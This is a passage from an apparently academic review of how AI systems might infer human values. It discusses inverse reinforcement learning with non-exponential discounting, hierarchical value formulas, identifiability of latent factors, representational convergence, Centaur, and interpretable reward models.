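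People do not always meet this condition. Experiments suggest that they discount hyperbolically, so that a reward t steps away has a weight such as 1/(1 + t). Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits afterwards are worth 30. Before she joins, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins. But once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of people who discount like this generally contains too little information to identify even their best policy. It is also unclear what "best" means here, since she wants to exercise when she decides to join but then prefers to go home.

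One response is to infer people's goals and irrationality together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone is not enough to do this. They use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's rewards into behaviour, including all her biases. We can see the problem with the three-year-olds who had to point at the tray they did not want, and often pointed at the one with five treats. Each row of the table pairs a goal with a planner that together produce this behaviour.

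| What the child wants | How the child chooses |
|---|---|
| More treats | Points at what she wants, despite the rule |
| Fewer treats | Points at what she doesn't want, despite the rule |
| Nothing | Points at five treats whatever she wants |
| To point at five treats | Does whatever is most rewarding now |

More experiments with trays would not reveal the child's goal. A planner can be any rule, so for every goal there is a planner that reproduces everything the child would do in any situation.

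Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory. Any pair of goal and planner that fits the behaviour contains a full description of it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The last two rows of the table add almost nothing to that description, so they are about as simple as possible. A sensible account is longer because it must also specify which actions are mistakes. The second row is about as simple as the first, since it only reverses the goal and the planner. An AI system that relied on behaviour alone could do great harm, because whatever it did for the child, some goal that fits her behaviour would make the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

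Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their argument depends on a "reasonable" programming language, and that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. In a contrived language, the sensible account could be the shortest. A bigger limitation is that the argument gives no reason to take the strange rows seriously. Nearly everybody would agree that the child wants more treats. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people can agree about this only because they share "normative assumptions" about what others want and the mistakes others make. They think a program would need these assumptions too.

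Economists already make assumptions of this kind. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serialized fiction, in which researchers assumed that giving up a story was worth zero and could then infer the value of reading each episode. In a study of professional tennis, researchers instead assumed that players wanted to win, and inferred what the players believed about their serves. If we assume that Ruth gets nothing from the ride or from arriving, we can infer that the concert is worth 10 to her. That assumption is probably right, but we would then be classing the ride as a means because of the assumption, not because of anything in her behaviour.

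Looking inside an agent can settle some of these questions. For example, a robot has to put box A into storage. Its top-level program calls for gripping A, but box B is in the way, and the lower-level program for moving B turns on music first. An outside observer can't tell whether the music is an error or a pleasure. It is an error if the code lists music as a way of gripping boxes, perhaps because vibrations once shook a box loose, but not if the code lists enjoyment as a goal alongside gripping B.

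It is still unclear whether the whole robot wants enjoyment or only one part of it does. The same question arises for a firm whose owners want profits and whose employees want an easy day. We could say that the firm wants profits and is bad at getting them, or that it wants some mixture of profits and easy days. These descriptions may be equally valid, but other parts of the firm might provide evidence for one of them. If auditors keep removing perks, that is evidence that the firm as a whole wants profits, while a personnel department that protects the perks is evidence for the mixture. In people, second-order desires could provide similar evidence. For example, Ruth's wish to be rid of the urge to look at her phone is a reason not to count that urge among her values.

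### Inferring values from other values

de Font-Reaulx is more optimistic, and starts from what he calls the value generalization problem. People care about far more things than their behaviour could ever show. He does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, for instance, but he has never had the chance to run away from one. Statistics can fill some of these gaps, as when Spotify predicts whether someone will like an unfamiliar band. They are less useful for very personal situations, and useless for new technologies or disasters that have no precedent.

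People manage such predictions easily. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is sure that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because the cousin presumably values health. Just as we explain actions by the values they serve, we can explain some values by others. He proposes this formula for the total worth of an outcome o to a person:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

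Here r(o) is what the outcome is worth in itself, and the sum covers the other outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on that it affects. The impact of o on an outcome x is

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(not x)P(not x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | not o) + V(not x)P(not x | not o)]

The first bracket is the expected worth of what happens to x if o occurs, and the second is its expected worth if o does not occur. P represents the probabilities the person assigns. De Font-Reaulx adds that these must describe what o would cause. For example, people who see a doctor are often ill, but the illness should not count against the visit because the visit did not cause it.

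His example is Miriam, who is deciding whether to have a flu vaccination. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to her, not having it is worth 0, and she believes that vaccination would cut her risk from 10 to 3 per cent. If she neither likes nor dislikes the injection itself, then

V(vaccinated) = 0 + (−100 × 0.03) − (−100 × 0.10) = −3 + 10 = +7

Vaccinating someone who was already immune would not change her risk, so it would be worth nothing. In standard reinforcement learning, however, the value of being vaccinated is the expected total reward from then on. This would be −3 for anyone with a 3 per cent risk, whether or not the vaccine had reduced that risk.

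The formula can also be applied repeatedly. Perhaps flu is worth only −60 to Miriam in itself, but would raise her chance of missing a concert from 10 to 90 per cent. If missing the concert is worth −50, this adds (−50 × 0.9) − (−50 × 0.1) = −40, bringing the total to −100. Vaccination then matters to her partly because it helps prevent flu, which matters partly because it could make her miss the concert. De Font-Reaulx warns that an observer using inverse reinforcement learning might conclude from Miriam's behaviour that she enjoys being vaccinated, much as they might conclude that Ruth enjoys trams. The observer would then have no reason to predict that Miriam also washes her hands.

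The formula works only if we know what Miriam believes. If she wrongly thinks that the vaccine would raise her risk of flu from 10 to 13 per cent, vaccination is worth −13 + 10 = −3 to her, and she refuses it because she dislikes flu. An observer who knew this value but assumed that she knew the true risks would solve −0.07 × V(flu) = −3, get about +43, and conclude that Miriam likes having flu. De Font-Reaulx raises the case of someone who smokes only because he believes it is harmless, and leaves open whether an AI system should help him smoke.

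The formula also takes the terminal values, r, as given. Reasoning from ends to means is easy, but many ends could explain the same means. Vaccination could be worth +7 to someone because it cuts the risk of something worth −100 by 7 percentage points, because it cuts the risk of something worth −50 by 14 points, or because they like injections. The scorpion is an easy case because nearly everyone values health. Predicting whether someone would accept a future in which people relive one perfect moment forever would be much harder, since this depends on how much that person values novelty for itself. De Font-Reaulx denies that human values are irreducibly complex. He gives good reasons to think that instrumental values are predictable, but the list of terminal values could still be long and messy.

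The formula also doesn't cover every kind of hierarchy. Because it adds up impacts, it gives the correct value of a bicycle frame to someone who already has wheels only if "having a whole bicycle" is one of the outcomes. Someone must also list novelty and improvement as outcomes before the formula can connect anything to them.

### Values and a person's picture of the world

Miriam's beliefs also determine what her values are about. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* describes an AI system that shows someone pictures of two possible worlds, one with a genocide taking place in an obscure country, and asks which is better. The person would much prefer the world without the genocide, but may not notice any difference between the pictures and so rate the two worlds about equally. As *The Pointers Problem Distilled* explains, a system that relied on such answers would optimize people's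 estimates of what they value instead of the things themselves.

The underlying difficulty is that people mostly value latent variables, which are things they infer but do not observe. Ruth wants her friend to enjoy the evening, but she can only see her friend smile. A system that learned from Ruth's reactions might try to make the friend smile. A system that understood Ruth better would have to find "my friend's enjoyment" in its own model of the world, which may contain no exact match. Some of the things people care about may not exist at all. Someone may sincerely want her grandmother's spirit to be at peace, but an accurate model of the world might contain nothing that corresponds to the spirit. So even a complete list of a person's terminal values would be useless to a system that couldn't work out what each item referred to.

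Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, goes further and argues that some of a person's values lie in how she divides up the possibilities. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish home and is now an atheist. Masha no longer believes that mixing meat and dairy matters. But when she plans lunch, she still asks whether to have meat or dairy, rather than whether to have something spicy, and this changes what she ends up eating.

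One could reply that Masha has merely kept an old habit of thought. Aronowitz cites evidence that people don't always divide up the world in the way that best serves their current goals. In one study, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when someone changed direction, which fits a difference in how the two languages describe motion. But the study was about events, not values, and Aronowitz knows of no research on whether people's former values survive in how they divide up their choices.

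She also describes Hamza, who cares about birds. When buying windows, he compares single and double glazing, although he knows that visible coatings protect birds much better. The usual view is that Hamza fully values birds but has framed his decision badly. Aronowitz argues that if he keeps framing decisions this way, he is ambivalent about birds. Both views predict the same purchases, so the dispute is partly about what to call a value.

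The choice of states matters in inverse reinforcement learning because the researcher has to make it before the program can infer any rewards. A researcher who recorded only whether a woman's lunches were spicy or mild might predict her orders fairly well without detecting any influence from her upbringing.

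## When a neural network can learn a function built in layers

A neural network can do some of this choosing itself, because its inner layers compute features that nobody listed in advance. Suppose Ruth judges an evening in stages. The playing and the choice of pieces determine how good the music is, her friend's mood and the conversation determine how good the company is, and judgments like these combine in further stages into a single rating. Could a network trained on her ratings learn this function, and would its layers match her stages?

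### What depth saves

Suppose eight facts about an evening, x₁ to x₈, combine in pairs:

f = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)))

Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, compared two kinds of network that could approximate such a function. A shallow network has one layer of units between its inputs and its output. In their deep network, a small group of units stands in for each h. To guarantee an error of at most ε, the networks need roughly this many units:

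shallow: ε^(−n/m)

deep: (n − 1) × ε^(−2/m)

Here n is the number of inputs, and m measures smoothness as the number of times the functions can be differentiated with a continuous result. With eight inputs, m = 2 and an error of 0.1, the shallow network needs about 10,000 units and the deep one about 70, up to constants. With 16 inputs, the figures are 100 million and 150. The deep network stays small because each h has only two inputs, however many the whole function has.

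The minimum is not smooth in this sense, because it has a corner where its two inputs are equal. For functions that may have corners but never change too steeply, the exponents become −n and −2. With eight inputs, the shallow network then needs about 100 million units and the deep one about 700.

These figures are for a shallow network that must be able to approximate any function of the given smoothness. If Ruth's values simply add up, the network needs only enough units for eight functions of one input each, or about 25 in the smooth case. The theorem also guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. A wide enough shallow network can approximate f to any accuracy, so accurate predictions are no evidence that a network contains anything like Ruth's tree.

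### How training can find the layers

In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) used an artificial task, the Random Hierarchy Model, to study training. A program picks a class, such as "good evening", and replaces it with a pair of high-level features, chosen at random from m equivalent pairs. It then replaces each of those features with a pair of lower-level ones in the same way, and continues for L levels. The network is given only the lowest-level features and the class. Pairs that stand for the same feature are synonyms, and no pair stands for two different features. For example, a warm night with a bicycle and a cold night with an empty tram might both stand for an easy journey.

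With eight classes, eight features at each level, m = 8 and L = 3, each example has eight inputs and there are about 16.8 million possible examples. Deep networks needed roughly (number of classes) × m^L examples, or 8 × 8³ = 4,096, to cut their error rate to a tenth of the rate from guessing. In a smaller version of the task, two-layer networks needed a substantial share of all possible examples.

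Deep networks succeed because swapping synonyms never changes the class, so within any class, synonyms appear as often as one another. With enough examples to distinguish these frequencies from chance, a network can group the synonyms and treat each group as one feature. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this by swapping synonyms in the input and measuring how much each layer's activity changed. In networks that had mastered the task, swaps at the lowest level barely changed activity from the second layer up, and swaps one level higher barely changed it from the third layer up. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that transformers, the networks behind chatbots, also learn to represent the hidden structure when trained to predict the next symbol in artificial languages of this general kind.

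In this artificial setting, a network that learns to predict also recovers much of the underlying structure. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a deep network trained one layer at a time can learn such tasks from roughly m^L examples. But they add that inputs and classes alone do not generally determine the exact rules. Each layer instead learns a proxy that is good enough for the next layer to use.

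Training also depends on each part being somewhat informative by itself. When Cagnetta and colleagues removed the correlations between parts and classes, deep networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90 per cent of the possible examples. A taste for novelty can also lack such correlations. Suppose Ruth enjoys Haydn only after a night of new music, and new music only after a night of Haydn, and hears each half the time. Neither tonight's programme nor last night's predicts her rating by itself, but the two together predict it perfectly. One comparison like this is easy to learn, but a network might be unable to learn a rule that combined dozens of them.

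Li and Mossel (2025), in *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions*, proved a related limit for functions of independent inputs. If every step departs from linear by at least some fixed amount, small disturbances in the inputs grow as they pass up the hierarchy, which makes the function hard to learn. Suppose the inputs are yes-or-no facts, a linear rule explains at most three-quarters of the variation at each step, and the disturbed inputs have a correlation of 0.9 with the originals. The correlation between the original and disturbed outputs is then at most 0.82 after three levels, 0.46 after ten and 0.05 after twenty. Because the bound is still high after three levels, this is a worry only if people's values are much deeper than the trees that decision analysts draw.

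### Learning from more than ratings

Ratings may be an inefficient way to learn a hierarchy. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) studies networks that predict hidden features they have already learned instead of raw symbols. Such a network groups the lowest-level synonyms, replaces each group with one new symbol, and repeats the process one level up. Every round is about as easy as the first, so extra levels make the hierarchy barely harder to learn. The table gives rough numbers for a hierarchy with five levels, eight symbols per level, eight classes and m = 8, in which each symbol expands into three others.

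| What the network learns to predict | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| The class | 8 × 8⁵ ≈ 262,000 |
| Missing raw symbols | 8 × 8⁶ ≈ 2.1 million |
| Its own hidden features | 8 × 8³ ≈ 4,100 |

The last method cannot learn the top level, because each class has the same number of equally likely expansions and the unlabelled data doesn't show which expansions belong to the same class. By analogy, a model might learn what an evening consists of from descriptions alone, but someone would still have to label which evenings are good.

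One could also ask Ruth what went into her verdict. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) treats the brain as a layered circuit whose owner can answer extra questions, where each answer is a majority vote among randomly chosen parts of a layer. With enough answers, a network can learn functions that are probably intractable to learn from verdicts alone, including some that contain a cryptographic code. However, the proof requires a great many questions, which together must cover every layer. Ruth can say whether the seats were comfortable, but she may have no access to the steps by which a phrase surprised her.

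### Why different factors can fit the same data

The Random Hierarchy Model makes strong assumptions, such as a fixed tree and unambiguous rules. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that a network cannot find the factors behind a set of data when it has neither such assumptions nor labels.

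Suppose the quality of the music and the quality of the company vary independently from evening to evening, each along the same bell curve centred on zero. Now define two mixtures:

first mixture = (music + company) ÷ √2

second mixture = (company − music) ÷ √2

The mixtures also vary independently, along the same bell curve, and anyone who knows both can work out the music and the company. So the two mixtures could produce any given records just as often as music and company could. Yet changing only the music changes both mixtures. Locatello and colleagues proved that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any independent factors that vary continuously. Roughly, one can stretch each factor until it follows a bell curve, mix them as above, and undo the stretching.

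Ratings may not help a model represent music and company separately. If Ruth rates each evening by adding the two, her rating is √2 times the first mixture, and a model could predict it perfectly from that mixture alone.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks, using six methods, on seven sets of images whose true factors they knew. Random starting points and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good networks without the true factors. They stress that a method can still succeed when the data have a helpful structure and the method is suited to it.

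Kong, Huang and colleagues (2023) worked out one such structure in *Identification of Nonlinear Latent Hierarchical Models*. Each hidden variable must have at least two "pure children", variables that depend directly on it and no other variable. For example, Ruth's enjoyment of the music has two pure children if it determines both how long she claps and whether she buys the recording, and nothing else in the model directly affects either. Its effects can then be distinguished from those of other hidden variables. Variables that share a parent must not influence one another, the functions must be smooth, and the observations together must contain full information about every hidden variable. Under these conditions, unlimited data determine the whole hierarchy and every variable in it, except for each variable's scale.

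People's values could easily break these rules. If good company improves Ruth's evening directly and also helps her enjoy the music, then good company is a parent of both her enjoyment and her verdict on the evening, and her enjoyment also influences her verdict.

In that model, higher variables cause lower ones. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, instead treat higher concepts as effects of lower ones. For example, wheels, a frame and handlebars make a bicycle only in the right arrangement. This is closer to how a verdict might arise from the features of an evening. They prove that each concept can be recovered separately if, among other conditions, concepts have few connections between them. That condition rests on the principle that the true model is the simplest one that fits. The principle may be reasonable for pictures of bicycles, but simplicity could not separate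 the goals of the child with the trays from her mistakes.

Experiments can replace some assumptions, much as diverting Ruth's tram could reveal her rewards. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes a result by Squires and colleagues for linear models. One perfect intervention on each hidden variable is enough to identify them all, and in the worst case that many are necessary. A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes. For example, a coin toss could decide who sits beside Ruth, but it would be much harder to set her sense of achievement at random.

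*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that differences between environments can reveal the hidden variables without an experiment on each one, provided the mechanisms change enough. However, the method may return a variable mixed with some of its causes, so a "music" score could partly reflect the company.

### Whether models and people converge

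Recovery would be easier if large networks came to represent the world as people do, since a few labels might then be enough to locate what people value. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) ran an early test of this idea in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They had people rate 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, on ten scales that included honesty and fairness. A simple program learned by trial and error on 25 of the actions, then had to choose among the other 25. To generalize, it used a language model's table of how similar the actions were.

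The program tended to choose better when this table was closer to people's own similarity judgements. The exception was the scale for how difficult an action was, where human-like tables did not reliably help with new actions. The program predicted a new action's rating from the ratings of similar actions, and the experiment did not test whether the program had found what honesty or fairness consists of.

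The language models in that experiment are now several generations old. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that models' representations converge with each other, and even with the human brain's, "already overwhelming", but adds that researchers do not agree on what the representations are converging to.

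Some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. They often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to match by luck. Two networks with 12 layers have 144 pairs of layers, and two with 48 have 2,304. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) estimated the effect of luck by shuffling the items, which paired one network's response to a picture with the other's response to an unrelated caption. After this correction, the trend in measures of overall similarity largely disappeared. The networks still had similar nearest neighbours for each item, but the distances between neighbours were not similar.

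You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They linked all the items in each network into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, and the trees from more capable networks had more links in common. The lengths of the links matched much less closely. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction for luck may have removed the trend in overall similarity, so they consider the question open.

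Adversarial examples are a reason to doubt that the overlap with people is complete. These are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a network misclassify them. If networks represented pictures just as people do, such changes would hardly matter. Wynn and colleagues cite evidence that networks with more human-like representations are less susceptible to these changes, which suggests that overlap is a matter of degree. A partial overlap may be good enough to predict Ruth's ratings of ordinary evenings. Relying on it is riskier in a system that searches for the evening with the highest predicted rating, because the search may settle on one that the network overrates.

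Two networks could represent exactly the same similarities between evenings even if one had a unit for music and the other had only units for the two mixtures of music and company. Replacing music and company with the mixtures only rotates the axes, which leaves every distance between evenings unchanged. If Ruth also rated some evenings for the music alone, we could use those ratings to find the direction for music in either network.

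## Models fitted to human choices and ratings

Researchers have fitted models to players' clicks in an online game, verdicts about fatal car accidents, millions of choices in psychology experiments, and ratings of chatbot replies. They usually report how well a model predicts cases it was not trained on. Far fewer check whether the model's parts correspond to anything people value, and in many studies the researchers chose those parts themselves.

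### People who plan in stages

Someone crossing a city usually chooses between walking, a bus and a taxi, without comparing every possible sequence of steps. She may not think of borrowing a friend's bicycle, although that would be fastest. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that if she takes a taxi, a program that models her as considering every option might infer that she likes sitting in taxis.

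They therefore added ready-made plans to inverse reinforcement learning. A plan is a series of actions that a person starts with one decision, such as "get to the station". The person's choice among plans and single actions follows the usual noisy-choice formula. The data contain only the actions, so the program accounts for every combination of plans that could have produced them.

Cundy and Filan fitted a model to thousands of games of Wikispeedia, in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another in as few clicks as possible. In their model, a player gets −1 for each click and 20 for reaching the target, and can use plans for reaching the articles that players visit most often, such as *United States* and *Europe*. The best fit had about 150 plans, with β at 0.4 for choosing what to do next and 3 for carrying out a plan. With these values of β, a player whose two options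 differ by one unit picks the better one 60 per cent of the time when choosing what to do next and 95 per cent of the time when carrying out a plan.

The researchers then showed the program the start of a new game and two possible targets, the real one and a random article equally far away. It picked the real target 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for a version without plans. Earlier researchers had done better with hand-made features based on the text of the articles.

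This is only weak evidence that players plan in stages. Cundy and Filan took the plans from a list of popular pages rather than learning them from individual players. Popular pages tend to have many links, so players may pass through *United States* without aiming for it. A model with no plans, only a general preference for well-connected pages, might gain the same four percentage points.

Cundy and Filan tested the structure itself with a simulated taxi driver, whose rewards and plans they knew. They told the program only that the driver had up to three plans for reaching places near the landmarks. After five trips, it gave the true rewards a probability of 0.55, while a program without plans gave them less than 0.03. In a related test, the program without plans gave the true rewards a lower probability as trips were added. More data can therefore make the inference worse if the program's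 model of how people plan is wrong. The number of possible combinations of plans grows exponentially, and Cundy and Filan could not infer plans this way for Wikispeedia.

In both cases, the hierarchy consists of means to a goal. A Wikispeedia player's only goal is to reach the target, and the model takes that goal as given.

### Whose welfare counts

Moral choices often involve trade-offs, because helping one person can mean failing another. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, propose that children learn to make these trade-offs by working out how much weight adults give to a few abstract principles. For example, one adult may put family first while another treats everyone equally.

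In their account, one person's utility can contain another's. Suppose Ruth's friend has a cousin Ruth has never met:

friend's utility = friend's welfare + ½ × cousin's welfare

Ruth's utility = Ruth's welfare + ½ × friend's utility

Substituting the first line into the second gives the cousin's welfare a weight of ¼ in Ruth's utility. Someone who cared about the cousin directly, also with a weight of ¼, would make all the same choices as Ruth. But if the friend fell out with the cousin and stopped caring about him, only Ruth would stop caring too.

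Children see each adult make only a few choices. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that children learn from these through hierarchical Bayesian inference, estimating a person's weights and the typical weights of her group at the same time. If nearly everyone in a family puts relatives first, a child who has seen an aunt make one ambiguous choice can guess that the aunt does too. The inference is hierarchical because people belong to groups, not because some values contain others.

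In the theory, people's own weights also change as they adopt the values of people they care about and adjust their principles to fit their feelings. Through this second process, someone who grows fond of one outsider may come to value that person's whole group. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues explored the model through simulations, which show how people could learn moral weights but not whether they do so this way.

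In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues applied a similar model to answers from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. The model describes each character by features such as age and sex, adds up the weighted features on each side, and turns the difference into a probability that the visitor will spare a given side. It assumes that each visitor's weights vary around those of a group. This pooling helped it predict new answers, since most visitors judged only a handful of dilemmas. However, the researchers chose both the features and the rule for adding them up.

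In *Scaling up psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) looked for patterns that such sums leave out. They trained a neural network on Moral Machine answers and searched for dilemmas that it predicted much better than a simple model did, because people's answers to those dilemmas followed some pattern that the simple model lacked. They found, for example, that crossing the road illegally counted less against children than against adults. A sum with one term for age and another for lawbreaking cannot express this, because the weight of lawbreaking depends on age. The researchers then confirmed the pattern in new experiments. This is better evidence about structure than a good fit to the original answers, because they had used those answers to find the pattern.

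### From gambles to Centaur

*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) uses human choices between about 10,000 pairs of gambles, enough to compare many structures, to train a series of networks with fewer and fewer restrictions. The expected-utility network could learn any value for each prize, but it had to multiply that value by the prize's probability and add up the results. Another network could also distort the probabilities. The least restricted network could let the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer, and it predicted choices best. A much simpler model did nearly as well by switching between two ways of valuing money and two ways of weighing probabilities.

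A model fitted to people's choices can learn their carelessness as well as their values, and these networks may have done so. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) noticed that the online participants split surprisingly evenly between gambles even when one was clearly better. When the researchers added random errors to the decisions of a network trained on laboratory choices, it predicted the online choices better than any other model that had not been trained on them.

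In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues modelled choices in many tasks besides gambles. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people, and used them to fine-tune Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers. They called the result Centaur. For people whose choices were not in its training data, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice they made, compared with 56 per cent for the original Llama and 57 per cent for psychologists' specialized models. It still predicted choices well when the spaceships in one task were replaced with magic carpets, and when people had three options in a kind of task that had only two in the training data.

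Centaur's accuracy does not show how people choose, and its 70 billion parameters are not labelled with what they represent. Its developers did use it to find a readable rule for one experiment, in which people judged which of two products was better from several experts' ratings. Their first rule set a strict priority, picking the product with more favourable ratings and consulting the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The choices that Centaur predicted better than this rule suggested that people combine the two considerations. A rule that weighed both predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur.

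Critics have shown that Centaur can behave very differently from people when the task changes. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, report that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test in which people manage about seven. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always answer "J". People would have answered "J", but Centaur often kept predicting the answers people had given under the original instructions. It may have learned patterns in the transcripts that have little to do with understanding the task.

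A model that reproduced how people choose should fail to recall digits when people do, whether or not its training included a list of 256. Centaur may still be a useful predictor within its limits, and it is reasonable to defend that use by pointing out that nobody trained it on such strange instructions.

### What reward models score

An ordinary reward model scores a chatbot's reply with no reasons attached. Several research groups have tried to break these scores into readable features. Most use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another network's activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list.

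Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM whose score is a plain sum:

reward = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Here z₁ is how active the first feature is when the model reaches the end of a reply, and w₁ is the weight the model learned for it. The largest version has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any one reply. The researchers trained the features on ordinary web text and the weights on comparisons of replies. A language model then described each feature from passages that activated it.

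Features for calculation and programming raise the score, and features for offensive language and harmful advice lower it. Some of the feature labels are doubtful. One feature that raises the score is labeled "ethical considerations", but it also activates on a routine invitation to ask further questions.

SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick the better reply, while a larger conventional reward model scored 71.8. When Zhang and colleagues replaced SARM's trained features with random ones, its score fell by only 5.2 points, to 68.4.

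*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison and found an even smaller difference. Its model measures a language model's activity along 256 directions, half associated with preferred replies and half with rejected ones, and a small network turns the measurements into a score. On three tests of safety and truthfulness, it picked the preferred reply in 90 to 94 per cent of new pairs, and in 88 to 93 per cent when the directions were random. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model's directions represent the things people care about. Chatbots trained with a reward model that used the selected directions did slightly better than those trained with one that used all of the language model's activity, although the two reward models were about equally accurate.

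Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for features in the differences between two replies. Their method separates the preferences a set of comparisons can measure from those the raters express. If both replies are always polite, for example, no one can tell from the comparisons whether raters value politeness. They find that a few readable features account for most of what can be predicted about raters' choices across seven data sets. The same feature can count for or against a reply, depending on where the ratings come from. Reddit users like jokes and informality, while raters in some other data sets dislike them.

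A mixture-of-experts reward model can allow for this, because it changes its weights with the question:

reward = Σ (weight of expert k for this question × expert k's score for the reply)

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, trained models with 20 "experts", each a small scoring rule inside the model. To find out what each expert did, they picked the pairs of replies where it contributed most to the difference in scores and asked a language model what the pairs had in common. They compared this method, CoCo, with SARM, the method of Movva and colleagues, and an earlier mixture of experts whose descriptions came from the questions each expert handled.

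| Model | Accuracy, general prompts | Accuracy, Reddit | Fit of descriptions, general prompts | Fit of descriptions, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | 76% | 63% | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Movva and colleagues | 60% | 65% | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Earlier mixture of experts | 84% | 70% | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| CoCo | 84% | 69% | 0.36 | 0.42 |

The last two columns give the correlation between how strongly a feature or expert responds to new examples and whether a language model classifies those examples as matching the description of that feature or expert. A correlation of 1 would be perfect. Even the best descriptions miss much of what the experts do, and the most accurate model does not have the best descriptions.

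Most of the preferences CoCo found on general prompts are about presentation. Of its 20 descriptions, 15 mention length, layout, tone or step-by-step answers. Three of these 15 are identical and are about following the format the user asked for. Only one of the 20 is plainly about truth, a preference for correcting false assumptions in the question. About half of the Reddit descriptions mention length or tone, such as "blunt, sardonic humor", and others concern personal experience, legal citations or the lore of fictional worlds. Some of these preferences are probably means to other ends. A reader may like numbered steps because they are easier to follow, but the descriptions do not include the reason.

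All these models are flat. SARM adds up its features. The mixtures change the weights from one question to the next, but no expert is built from other experts. SparseRM's small network could combine its directions in more complicated ways, but nobody has given those combinations readable names. A flat model may still predict well for someone whose values form a tree, if the tree reduces to a plain sum.

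Higher-order values are also hard to recover from these data. A rater who has read nine numbered lists may be tired of them and mark down the tenth. A model that processes each pair separately cannot connect the low rating to the earlier nine, so at best it learns an average dislike of lists. Humour may be an exception because a joke usually depends on surprise within a single reply, but "witty" could also describe a tone. The absence of novelty and improvement from these results is therefore not evidence that raters don't care about them.

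Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true structure behind the ratings, so their measures cannot show that a description is complete or the only one possible. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* compares the known feedback a chatbot received in training with estimates of that feedback. Simple programs called probes make these estimates from the chatbot's internal activity. Agreement would show that the chatbot had learned which outputs people approved of, but not that it had learned why.

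### Learning values and their weights

Researchers can check whether a method recovers the right structure by applying it to simulated agents whose values they chose. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their program first learns what each value means, for example how comfortable a given road is. It then learns from an agent's behavior how much weight the agent gives to each value.

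For the first stage, the program sees pairs of action sequences, such as two routes across a city, with a number for how much better one is than the other on a single value. If A is a route's score on that value, the number is

y = exp(A of first route) ÷ [exp(A of first route) + exp(A of second route)]

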